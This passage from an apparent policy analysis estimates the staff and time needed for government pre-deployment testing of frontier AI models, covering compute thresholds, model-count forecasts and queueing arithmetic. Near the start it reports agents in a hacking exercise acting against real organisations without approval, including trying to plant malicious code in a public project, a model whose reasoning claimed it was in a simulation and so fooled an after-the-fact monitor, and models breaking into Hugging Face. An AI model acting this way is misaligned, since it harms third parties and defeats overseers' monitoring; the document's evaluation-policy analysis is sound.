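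UK AISI had an incident of its own on 28 July, during a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given seven models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, models took harmful actions against real people or organisations without the testers' approval. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

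Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the follow-up work took much longer. They stopped related evaluations, reviewed all 122 runs and began an audit of past tests. At one hour of expert time per run, the first review alone would have taken about three person-weeks. UK AISI published an analysis of the models' behaviour on 23 October, almost three months after the incident.

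Most of that is a one-time cost, but testers now also have to do more before and during every cyber evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- They run tests without internet access by default and check before every evaluation that the environment has no other way out.
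- They have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision.
- They confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- They state in every prompt which targets and actions the model may use.
- They monitor each run while it is in progress and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

UK AISI is making similar changes, including live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Once a team has secured an environment, it can reuse most of this work for the next model, but supervision and monitoring will still take time. Automated monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the July behaviour, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning included a claim that the model was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

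### Is the effort rising or falling?

Repeating the 2024 tests on a 2026 model would probably take less staff time than the original tests did, because the tasks already exist and newer models are better at using tools. But the institutes already had Inspect and automated graders when they tested o1, so the 2024 estimate includes the time these tools save. The main additions since then are early stopping and better tools for searching transcripts.

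| Step | What has changed since 2024 | Staff time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tasks | Institutes reuse tasks, but models outgrow them quickly | Probably higher |
| Elicitation | Two weeks of experiments for one hacking agent | Higher, unless the results carry over |
| Running tests | Longer runs, but early stopping cuts the number of attempts | About the same |
| Scoring | Automated in both periods | About the same |
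| Reading transcripts | More to check, with help from AI tools | Higher |
| Testing safeguards | Hours instead of minutes, and more retesting | Higher by hours or days |
| Security | New checks and live monitoring | Higher |

By a rough calculation, the work per model may have grown from 40 person-weeks to as many as 75. Two weeks of elicitation by a team of four would add eight person-weeks, reading 475 transcripts would add two, and security checks might add one, for a total of 51. If two new subjects, such as monitoring and unrequested harmful behaviour, each need four people for two or three weeks, the total is 67 to 75, near the top of the range of 15 to 75 for running one assessment. This could be too high, because the original 40 already included some elicitation and reading, and the team sizes are assumptions.

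A thorough test therefore probably takes more effort than in 2024, perhaps by half or more. The institutes may not be putting more effort into each model, though, because they can choose to test less. UK AISI's published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, for example, focused on hacking. On the same assumptions, testing one subject, with transcript reading and security checks but no long elicitation project, would take about 11 to 15 person-weeks.

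## How many models cross the compute thresholds each year

A full test of one model probably takes 15 to 75 person-weeks, so the total work depends on how many models governments would have to test. No law with a compute threshold requires a government to test every model above it, but the number of those models is a natural starting point for estimating the workload of a mandatory scheme.

### The thresholds in law

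The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose", and its developer has to document it and publish a summary of the training data. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk.

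A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the higher threshold, or of learning that it will (Algolia's *AI Act*, a searchable copy of the provisional text). The developer can contest the classification at the same time, for example with evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" (Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*). If the classification stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

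The Act therefore makes the developer do the testing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Within four weeks it had sent formal requests for information, some about safety, security and independent evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office may evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. Most models above the threshold may never get a government test in the EU.

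The Act's timing also differs from that of pre-deployment testing, because the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market and excludes those still in research and development. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Chinese technology site Huxiu called this exclusion a loophole, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing.

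California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model above the threshold when it releases it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties. Neither law creates a state laboratory to test models.

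Two earlier American rules also used 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models above that level and to share the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

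Trump's order of June 2026 uses a classified hacking benchmark instead of compute, and the director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company can therefore calculate in advance whether its model will cross the European or Californian compute threshold, but not whether it will meet the federal benchmark.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Must a government test every model? |
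|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notification, the developer's own tests, incident reports, security | No, but the AI Office may test |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Public safety framework and reports, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | From January 2027 | Similar to California | No |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government, including the developer's test results | No |
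| US export rule, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Rescission announced in May 2025 | Limits on exporting model weights | No |
| US executive order, 2026 | Classified hacking benchmark | Voluntary | Government access before trusted partners, for up to 30 days | No |

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The most detailed estimate of how many models these thresholds will cover comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They used the records on notable models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their method has three steps:

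1. They projected the total compute that the world will use for AI. One source gave growth of 3.4 times a year, based on forecasts of chip supply and spending on data centres. Past training runs gave 6.3 times a year. Giving the first figure three times the weight of the second produced a median of about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other uses.
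3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the training compute, models between ten and a hundred times smaller took about 9%, and so on.

The third step also depends on the size of the largest model. Kumar and Manning assumed it would take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, with values in the middle more likely than those at the ends. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and counted the models above each threshold.

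A simplified version of the calculation shows where the numbers come from. Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP in a year on models they release, and the largest model uses 16% of it, or 1.6 × 10^26. Models at least a tenth that size use 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^26. If their sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses about 39% as much compute as the largest, or about 6 × 10^25, so there are about 15 of them.

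The next group down has a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so it contains about 15 models too. If total compute grows tenfold the following year, every model is ten times larger and each group still has about 15, but one more group is above any fixed threshold. At growth of 4.1 times a year, about 60% of a group moves above the threshold each year, which adds roughly nine models to the annual number of new models above it. This is close to Kumar and Manning's result for the EU threshold, where the median number of new models rises by eight to ten every year.

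They forecast a cumulative total of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals. They also predicted a median of 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by then.

They also estimated how many models a moving threshold would cover. Under such a rule, a regulator might identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. The median estimate is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35 across those years. The number hardly changes because the threshold rises with the largest model. It depends mostly on how concentrated the industry is. In the simplified calculation, about five models can be above the threshold if the largest takes half of all training compute, and about 46 if it takes 5%.

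A threshold that rises with the compute used to train the largest model would save testers a lot of work. In 2028, by the median forecast, about 48 new models will cross 10^25 FLOP, but only about 15 will use at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. The argument for a fixed threshold is that a model may be dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of how far it is behind the leader. If a model that can plan a cyberattack needs 10^26 FLOP today, a second one trained with the same compute in two years will be at least as capable, and probably more so because training methods improve, but a moving threshold might not cover it.

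### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the compute of the largest training run instead of total compute. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying investment in the largest computing cluster by performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then estimated that the number of notable models published each year will grow 18% annually, and drew their training compute from the historical pattern, in which a few models are close to the largest and many are much smaller.

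The median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The low scenario gives 61 by 2030, assuming that investment levels off and only three models a year are close to the largest. The high scenario gives 528, assuming that the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and over 50 models a year are near the frontier.

Both forecasts are running totals, but testers need to know how many new models cross the thresholds each year. The table shows the increase from each year's total to the next.

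| New models in the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI | 10 | 20 | 50 | About 78 |
| Within ten times of the largest, Kumar and Manning | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Epoch AI's last figure is an average for 2028 and 2029. The first three rows are differences between medians, which only approximate the median number of new models, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. At the 95th percentile, Kumar and Manning's total number of models above 10^25 grows by 55 in 2026 and by 105 in 2028.

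The forecasts agree fairly well for 2026 but differ by a factor of two for 2027, partly because Kumar and Manning expected developers to shift compute from training to serving users that year. This shift lowers their forecast growth in training compute for 2027 from 4.1 times to about 3.1 times, while Epoch AI's forecast has the largest run still growing 4.6 times. The finances of OpenAI and its competitors will probably determine which forecast is closer, since serving customers also brings in the revenue that pays for training.

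The agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks because both forecasts rely on the same database. Epoch AI tested its method by predicting 2024 from data up to 2022, and was off by five models on average, or a quarter of its figure for 2026. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals included every count from 2020 to 2023, but this was an easier test because they had fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023.

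### Models known so far

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Kumar and Manning's median total was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, one more than Epoch found. Another 22 models might also have been above the threshold. If all of them were, the total would be 55, which is within Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2025.

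Both models that the American and British institutes tested together in 2024 are on the list. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It gave no figure for o1 but thought it was above 10^25. Claude would therefore have been subject to the EU's stricter rules but not to California's, unless the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

Of the 33 models, 21 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which have testing agreements with the American centre. Microsoft, the fifth company with an agreement, had none of the 33. A testing scheme limited to these five companies would have missed the other twelve models, more than a third of the total, which came from developers such as Meta, France's Mistral and several Chinese companies.

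Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the total to three. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2025 was seven models, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI's was ten.

Outsiders know too little to say whether both forecasts were too high. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either the growth had slowed or companies had stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate the size of their models.

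The second explanation seems more likely, at least in part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. One million H100s could handle dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI also needs its chips for research and for its users, but a chip shortage is not limiting the number of models above the EU threshold.

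### Why the counts are uncertain

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. It had high-precision estimates for nine of its 33 models, mostly based on the size of the model and its training data. For another eight it had no figure, only a judgement that they were probably above the threshold. Epoch AI's database allows for errors of a factor of 3 in records labelled "confident", 10 in "likely" ones and 30 in "speculative" ones.

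For some models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Similarly, Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold.

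These errors matter more for planning than for enforcement, because developers know their own figures and have to tell the Commission. Under *Article 52*, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list seems to have appeared by late 2026, but one would replace most of the guesswork about how many models cross the EU threshold.

Estimates based on a model's size and original training data also leave out compute used after initial training. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The EU and California both count cumulative compute, and Huxiu noted that California's law includes retraining. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's cumulative compute is legally above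 10^26, but an outsider who estimates only the initial training would put it below.

A modified model also counts as a separate model under the EU guidelines, as Epoch AI summarised them, if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Companies that heavily modify someone else's model could also come under the rules, and Kumar and Manning warned that their forecast leaves out such companies.

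Epoch AI's forecast counts each initial training run as one model. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 together because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. This is reasonable for measuring how much compute the industry uses but not for planning tests. R1 was a reasoning model with different abilities, so a tester who had already assessed V3 would still have had to test R1.

The shared database also leaves out less prominent models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria for a notable model, such as wide use or high cost. Models close to the largest in size almost always qualify, but 10^25 FLOP will be far below the frontier by 2028, so the forecast of 165 models is probably too low.

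Other errors make the count too high. Some models above 10^25 FLOP are available only in China, and neither European nor American rules would apply to them. Kumar and Manning also doubted that image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo) generate video. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI listed it.

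### Counting releases instead

Since nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the 2026 models took, the number of releases is a more practical measure of recent demand for testing. The table lists the major models that the five companies with American agreements released or announced between April and mid-October 2026. Dates marked "by" are the latest possible release or announcement dates, taken from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* and *Data Insights*, which mention tests of the models.

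| Model | Company | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) | OpenAI | July |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | By 8 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | By 8 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | By 16 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By 16 September |
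| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | By 12 October |

That is nine launches in six and a half months, or about 17 a year. Three of the launches had two models each, so counting models instead gives twelve, or about 22 a year. The right count depends on the test. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, testers need to measure its hacking skills only once but have to test both sets of safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also came from a single training run.

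The list has no models from xAI or Microsoft and only one from Google, and it leaves out the small updates that companies make between launches. Twenty a year is therefore a cautious estimate for the five companies together. The pace was already high in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes six leading models that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI released between 10 June and 24 November 2025: o3-pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

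The American order of June 2026 could cover far fewer models than that. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the voluntary framework applies to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to "incremental version numbers", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). On a strict reading, that could limit the framework to three or four of the nine launches, such as Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

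The government has not followed such a strict reading. Officials held up the release of GPT-5.6 even though its name marked it as an incremental version. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA gets that access, the American programme would have to handle at least the 20 or so models a year from the five companies, and more if other developers join.

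## Whether testing capacity can keep up

An institute's throughput, the number of models it can assess in a year at a given depth, depends on four numbers:

*Throughput = evaluators × working weeks × share of time spent on testing ÷ person-weeks per model*

The American centre has about 30 staff. If they work 46 weeks a year and spend 26% of that time running tests, as the Institute for Progress' budget suggests, they have about 360 person-weeks a year for testing, enough for nine models at 40 person-weeks each. On the same assumptions, UK AISI's 100 technical staff have about 1,200 person-weeks, enough for 30 models.

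| Staff | Models a year at 15 person-weeks each | At 40 | At 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (American centre) | 24 | 9 | 5 |
| 59 (White House request for 2027) | 47 | 18 | 9 |
| 100 (UK AISI, technical staff) | 80 | 30 | 16 |
| 185 (Institute for Progress' full centre) | 148 | 55 | 30 |

The American centre did complete about 24 evaluations a year, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because the figure of 15 person-weeks came from dividing the centre's time by those same evaluations.

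The formula also treats staff as interchangeable, but a chemist can't take over a hacking test. If every model needs a test in every subject, the team that can test the fewest models sets the limit for the whole institute. Suppose its cyber team has five people who spend half their time running tests. That gives them 115 person-weeks a year for testing. At 13 person-weeks per hacking test, they can assess about nine models a year, even if the institute hires more biologists.

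### How many tests run at once

The average number of tests under way (L) equals the number of models arriving per week (λ) multiplied by the number of weeks each test takes (W). This is Little's law, L = λW, which John Little proved in 1961. It holds for any pattern of arrivals, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that it is exact over a finite period, such as one year.

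The launches since April are the best guide to how often new models arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, according to ITPro, which brings the count from twelve to fifteen. Fifteen models in six and a half months is about 28 a year. Some of them share a training run, so 25 a year is a reasonable round figure.

If each test takes four weeks, testing 25 models a year means an average of 1.9 tests are under way at any time.

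The number of tests under way varies widely around its average of 1.9. If release dates are random and the institute starts every test immediately, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the institute has no tests running about 15% of the time, one 28%, two 27%, three 17%, and four or more 13%, or almost seven weeks a year. A test of 40 person-weeks needs ten people for four weeks, so the institute needs 19 testers on average but at least 40 during those seven weeks.

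The load could more than double by the end of the decade. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which is about 57 new models a year and 4.4 tests at once. (With its exact median of 235 models, the rate is 68 a year.)

Those models would also need new tests. Developing and running tests at the depth used in 2024 took roughly 40 to 130 person-weeks per model, and the work may since have grown by half, to between 60 and 200. At that larger estimate, testing 57 models a year would take about 75 to 250 full-time staff. The two institutes together have about 130 people, who also have other duties.

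### Low, middle and high cases

The next table combines the uncertain inputs into low, middle and high cases. The low case uses Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP grows from about 10 to 61 in three years. The middle case uses the current pace of releases, and the high case uses Epoch AI's median path.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
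| Models a year | 17 | 25 | 57 |
| Person-weeks per model | 15 | 40 | 75 |
| Share of staff time spent running tests | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| Tests under way, at four weeks each | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Person-weeks of testing a year | 255 | 1,000 | 4,275 |
| Staff needed | 11 | 84 | 715 |

The American centre is large enough to handle the low case, and UK AISI is large enough to handle the middle one. The high case is an outer limit because it requires three unfavourable assumptions to hold at once. An institute with that much testing to do would also probably not let its staff spend 87% of their time on other work.

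Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which of them matters most.

| Input | Range | Staff needed | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks per model | 15 to 75 | 31 to 157 | 5.0 |
| Share of staff time spent running tests | 50% to 13% | 43 to 167 | 3.8 |
| Models a year | 17 to 57 | 57 to 191 | 3.4 |

Person-weeks per model have the largest effect on how many staff are needed, and they are the input that institutes control, because they decide how deeply to test. The number of new models would matter more in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, where the total rises from about 80 models to 528 in three years. Testing the resulting 149 new models a year would take about 500 staff, even if the other inputs kept their middle values.

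### Waiting or going without

The middle case has just enough staff for a year's tests, but too few to handle busy periods. Eighty-four people who spend 26% of their time on tests amount to about 19 testers at any moment, slightly less than two teams of ten. Two full teams could finish 26 tests a year, one more than the 25 required, so they would almost never have a free week to catch up after a busy one.

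The table below compares two, three and four teams. It assumes that models arrive at random and that test lengths vary widely around an average of four weeks. In the middle columns, every model is tested before release, after waiting for a free team if necessary. In the last column, no developer waits, and a model that arrives when all the teams are busy is released untested.

| Teams of ten | Models that have to wait | Average wait | Models released untested if nobody waits |
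|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 49 weeks | 39% |
| 3 | 41% | 11 days | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 2 days | 9% |

The 49-week wait is a long-run average, and a queue that long would take years to build up. If every test took exactly four weeks, waits would be about half as long. Either way, the third team would greatly shorten the wait. But three teams need 30 testers at any moment, which at a 26% share requires a staff of about 130.

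The last column is closer to the present arrangement, since testing is voluntary and developers mostly keep to their own release dates. A shortage of testers therefore leads to models being tested lightly or not at all, without a visible queue. In practice, an institute would probably split its staff among the models and test each one less deeply.

Larger institutes cope better when models arrive at random times. Seven teams testing 57 models a year would keep the average wait to about two days, the same as four teams testing 25 a year. They could handle 2.3 times as many models with only 1.75 times as many teams because a team that finishes early can take whichever model comes next. This is an argument for pooling American and British testers, or at least for dividing the models between them.

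### Bunched releases

Suppose one team tests a little over ten models a year and each test takes exactly four weeks, so the team is busy 80% of the time. For the same amount of work, the average wait depends on when models arrive. If one arrives every five weeks, no model waits. If the same number arrive at random, the average wait is eight weeks, and if they arrive at random in pairs, it is 18 weeks.

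A testing team can't save idle time for later. A free week in March doesn't help it test models that arrive together in April. If two models arrive at once, the second has to wait for the first and for everything already in the queue.

Real releases bunch together. At 40 person-weeks each, the three models released on 22 September would have needed 120 person-weeks of testing, which would take the roughly 22 full-time testers in the middle case about five and a half weeks if they did nothing else. Companies also watch one another's launches, so release dates are probably less random than the calculations assume, and the waits in the table above are more likely to be too short than too long.

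An institute could spread out its work by asking developers to book testing slots. But a developer would have to commit to a date, and tell the government about it, months before knowing whether the model will be ready.

### Steps that must follow one another

Hiring more testers shortens the wait for testing much more than it shortens each test, because each round of prompt adjustments has to wait for the one before it. Safeguard testing also happens in successive rounds. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations feed a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. Testers can't begin the second round until the developer has finished the fixes.

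Suppose ten people take four weeks to test a model. Two of those weeks are work that can be divided among more people, and the other two are steps that extra staff can't speed up. Twenty people would then need three weeks, and a hundred would need a little over two. No amount of hiring would bring the test below two weeks.

If an institute with three teams adds a fourth, the time from a model's arrival to the end of its test falls from about 5.5 weeks to 4.3. A fifth or sixth team saves hardly any more time, because almost all that remains is the test itself. Experienced testers also have to stop testing to train new staff, so hiring during a busy month may delay results.

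### The case that testing would become a bottleneck

President Trump said he dropped the first version of his testing order because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This worry has some basis if testing becomes mandatory and the American centre has to do all of it. At 40 person-weeks per model, the centre could test nine of the 25 models that arrive in a year. Testing the other 16 would take another 21 months, even if no new models arrived.

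Growth in the number of large models would make it even harder for testing capacity to keep up. Epoch AI warned that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP could become hard to use for regulation within a few years, because so many models will exceed it.

Testing each model may also take more work. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that moving from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents adds sources of variation to the result. With more variation, testers need more attempts to get a precise score.

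In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. He calls this gap "verification asymmetry" and, contrary to Trump, concludes that the government should build up that capacity.

The argument holds only if every model gets a full test and the government does the testing with roughly its current staff. People who want more testing have proposed ways to change each condition.

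### Full tests for a few models

The easiest change is to give most models a light check and fully test only the most capable ones. A light check could mean rerunning the automated tests, which might take two people two weeks. If five of 25 models got a full test of 75 person-weeks and the other 20 got a light check, the total would be 455 person-weeks, compared with 1,875 if all 25 got the full test.

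Even 455 person-weeks is more than the American centre's capacity of 360. The centre could keep up only if it limited full tests to their 2024 breadth, at 40 person-weeks each, which would reduce the total to 280.

Light checks take little time and staff only when the tests already exist. Scale AI's partnership with the American centre began in February 2025, according to FedScoop, and produced its first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. Experts wrote the questions and people with doctorates reviewed them. Scale could then run the benchmark on about 30 models.

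David Sacks' narrow reading of the June order would produce something like this division. The order's classified hacking benchmark already works as a screen, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors.

A light check would be likely to underestimate a model's capabilities, because it would skip elicitation and the hundreds of pages of output that, according to the Institute for Progress, testers have to read. If five models a year need a full test and the check misses one in ten of them, a dangerous model gets through every two years on average.

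The results may also be a poor guide to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. A full test has this problem too, but a light check covers fewer settings.

### One test per model family

A second way to save work is to test one model from each training run and apply the results to the other models from that run. Epoch AI counts one model per training run in its forecasts, but it does so to measure training and doesn't propose it as a rule for testing.

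The 15 models since April came out in 11 launches. If the models in each launch share a training run, the yearly total would fall from about 28 full tests to 20. The other eight models would still need their own safeguard tests, at perhaps ten person-weeks each. The work would then take 880 person-weeks a year instead of 1,120, about a fifth less.

That gain is modest and shrinks as developers do more of their training after the initial run. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the variants it leaves out could be significant, as DeepSeek's R1 was. An institute would have to test a variant to know whether it is significant, which reduces the amount of testing saved. It would also need the developer to disclose which models share a training run, since outsiders often can't tell.

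### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on training compute must either cover many models or raise its threshold over time. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover about 15 models a year. They expect 48 models to cross the EU's fixed threshold in 2028. At 40 person-weeks per model, testing would take 600 person-weeks a year under the first threshold and 1,920 in 2028 under the EU's.

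The saving depends on a few companies staying far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 differ widely in how many models will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest:

| Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 | Models near the largest that year | Full-time testers needed at 40 person-weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 11 | 10 |
| Aggressive | 56 | 49 |

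The moving threshold requires almost as many testers in the aggressive scenario as a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP does on the median path. A moving threshold limits the workload only if AI spending remains concentrated, and it helps less as the industry becomes more competitive.

A testing threshold that moves with the frontier is also hard to maintain, because someone has to find out every few months how much compute the largest training run used, and most developers keep this secret. The main objection is still that a model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. An institute could give light checks to models below the threshold, but these would take up some of the time saved.

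### Private testers

Several proposals would move some of the testing out of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a federal body that accredits private auditors, pays them from an opt-in industry fee and decides which auditor examines which model, a choice developers currently make themselves.

A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the American centre license and oversee "independent verification organizations". According to Transformer, the draft requires frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but doesn't force them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have not yet introduced it.

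The fee would be small by the industry's standards. At the government's rate of about $7,600 per person-week, 1,000 person-weeks of testing a year would cost $7.6 million, and private firms charging three times that rate would cost under $25 million. But companies that don't opt in to the clearinghouse's fee would pay nothing, and testing their models would add to the government's workload.

Independence is harder to secure with money. NPR reported that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. Assigning auditors centrally would reduce the conflicts, but auditors would still have only the access that developers allow.

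Licensing also takes up government staff time. If the American centre repeated one audit in five to check the auditors' work, it would spend 200 person-weeks a year at the current number of models, more than half of its testing time. Private auditors also hire from the same small group of experts as the government, so for the first few years licensing might mostly move testers from one employer to another.

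Other proposals would use organisations that already employ such people. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors for the government's cyber tests. These centres don't depend on money from developers, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Their staff presumably have other projects, though, and handing over a model and its results adds sequential steps. If the handover adds a week to each assessment, the average number under way rises from 1.9 to 2.4.

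Taylor's proposal would help both private and government testers. He wants public, standardised testing tools with built-in formal checks, which a computer can verify step by step like a mathematical proof. Shared tools would save each tester from building its own and make results easier to compare. But models learn the answers to public tests, so many of the questions would have to stay secret even if the tools were public. Formal checks also work much better for code and mathematics than for judging whether laboratory advice is dangerous.

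### More money

Groups that disagree about much else support more funding for the American centre. The Institute for Progress wants it to receive $84 million a year. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's *City Journal*, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to AP.

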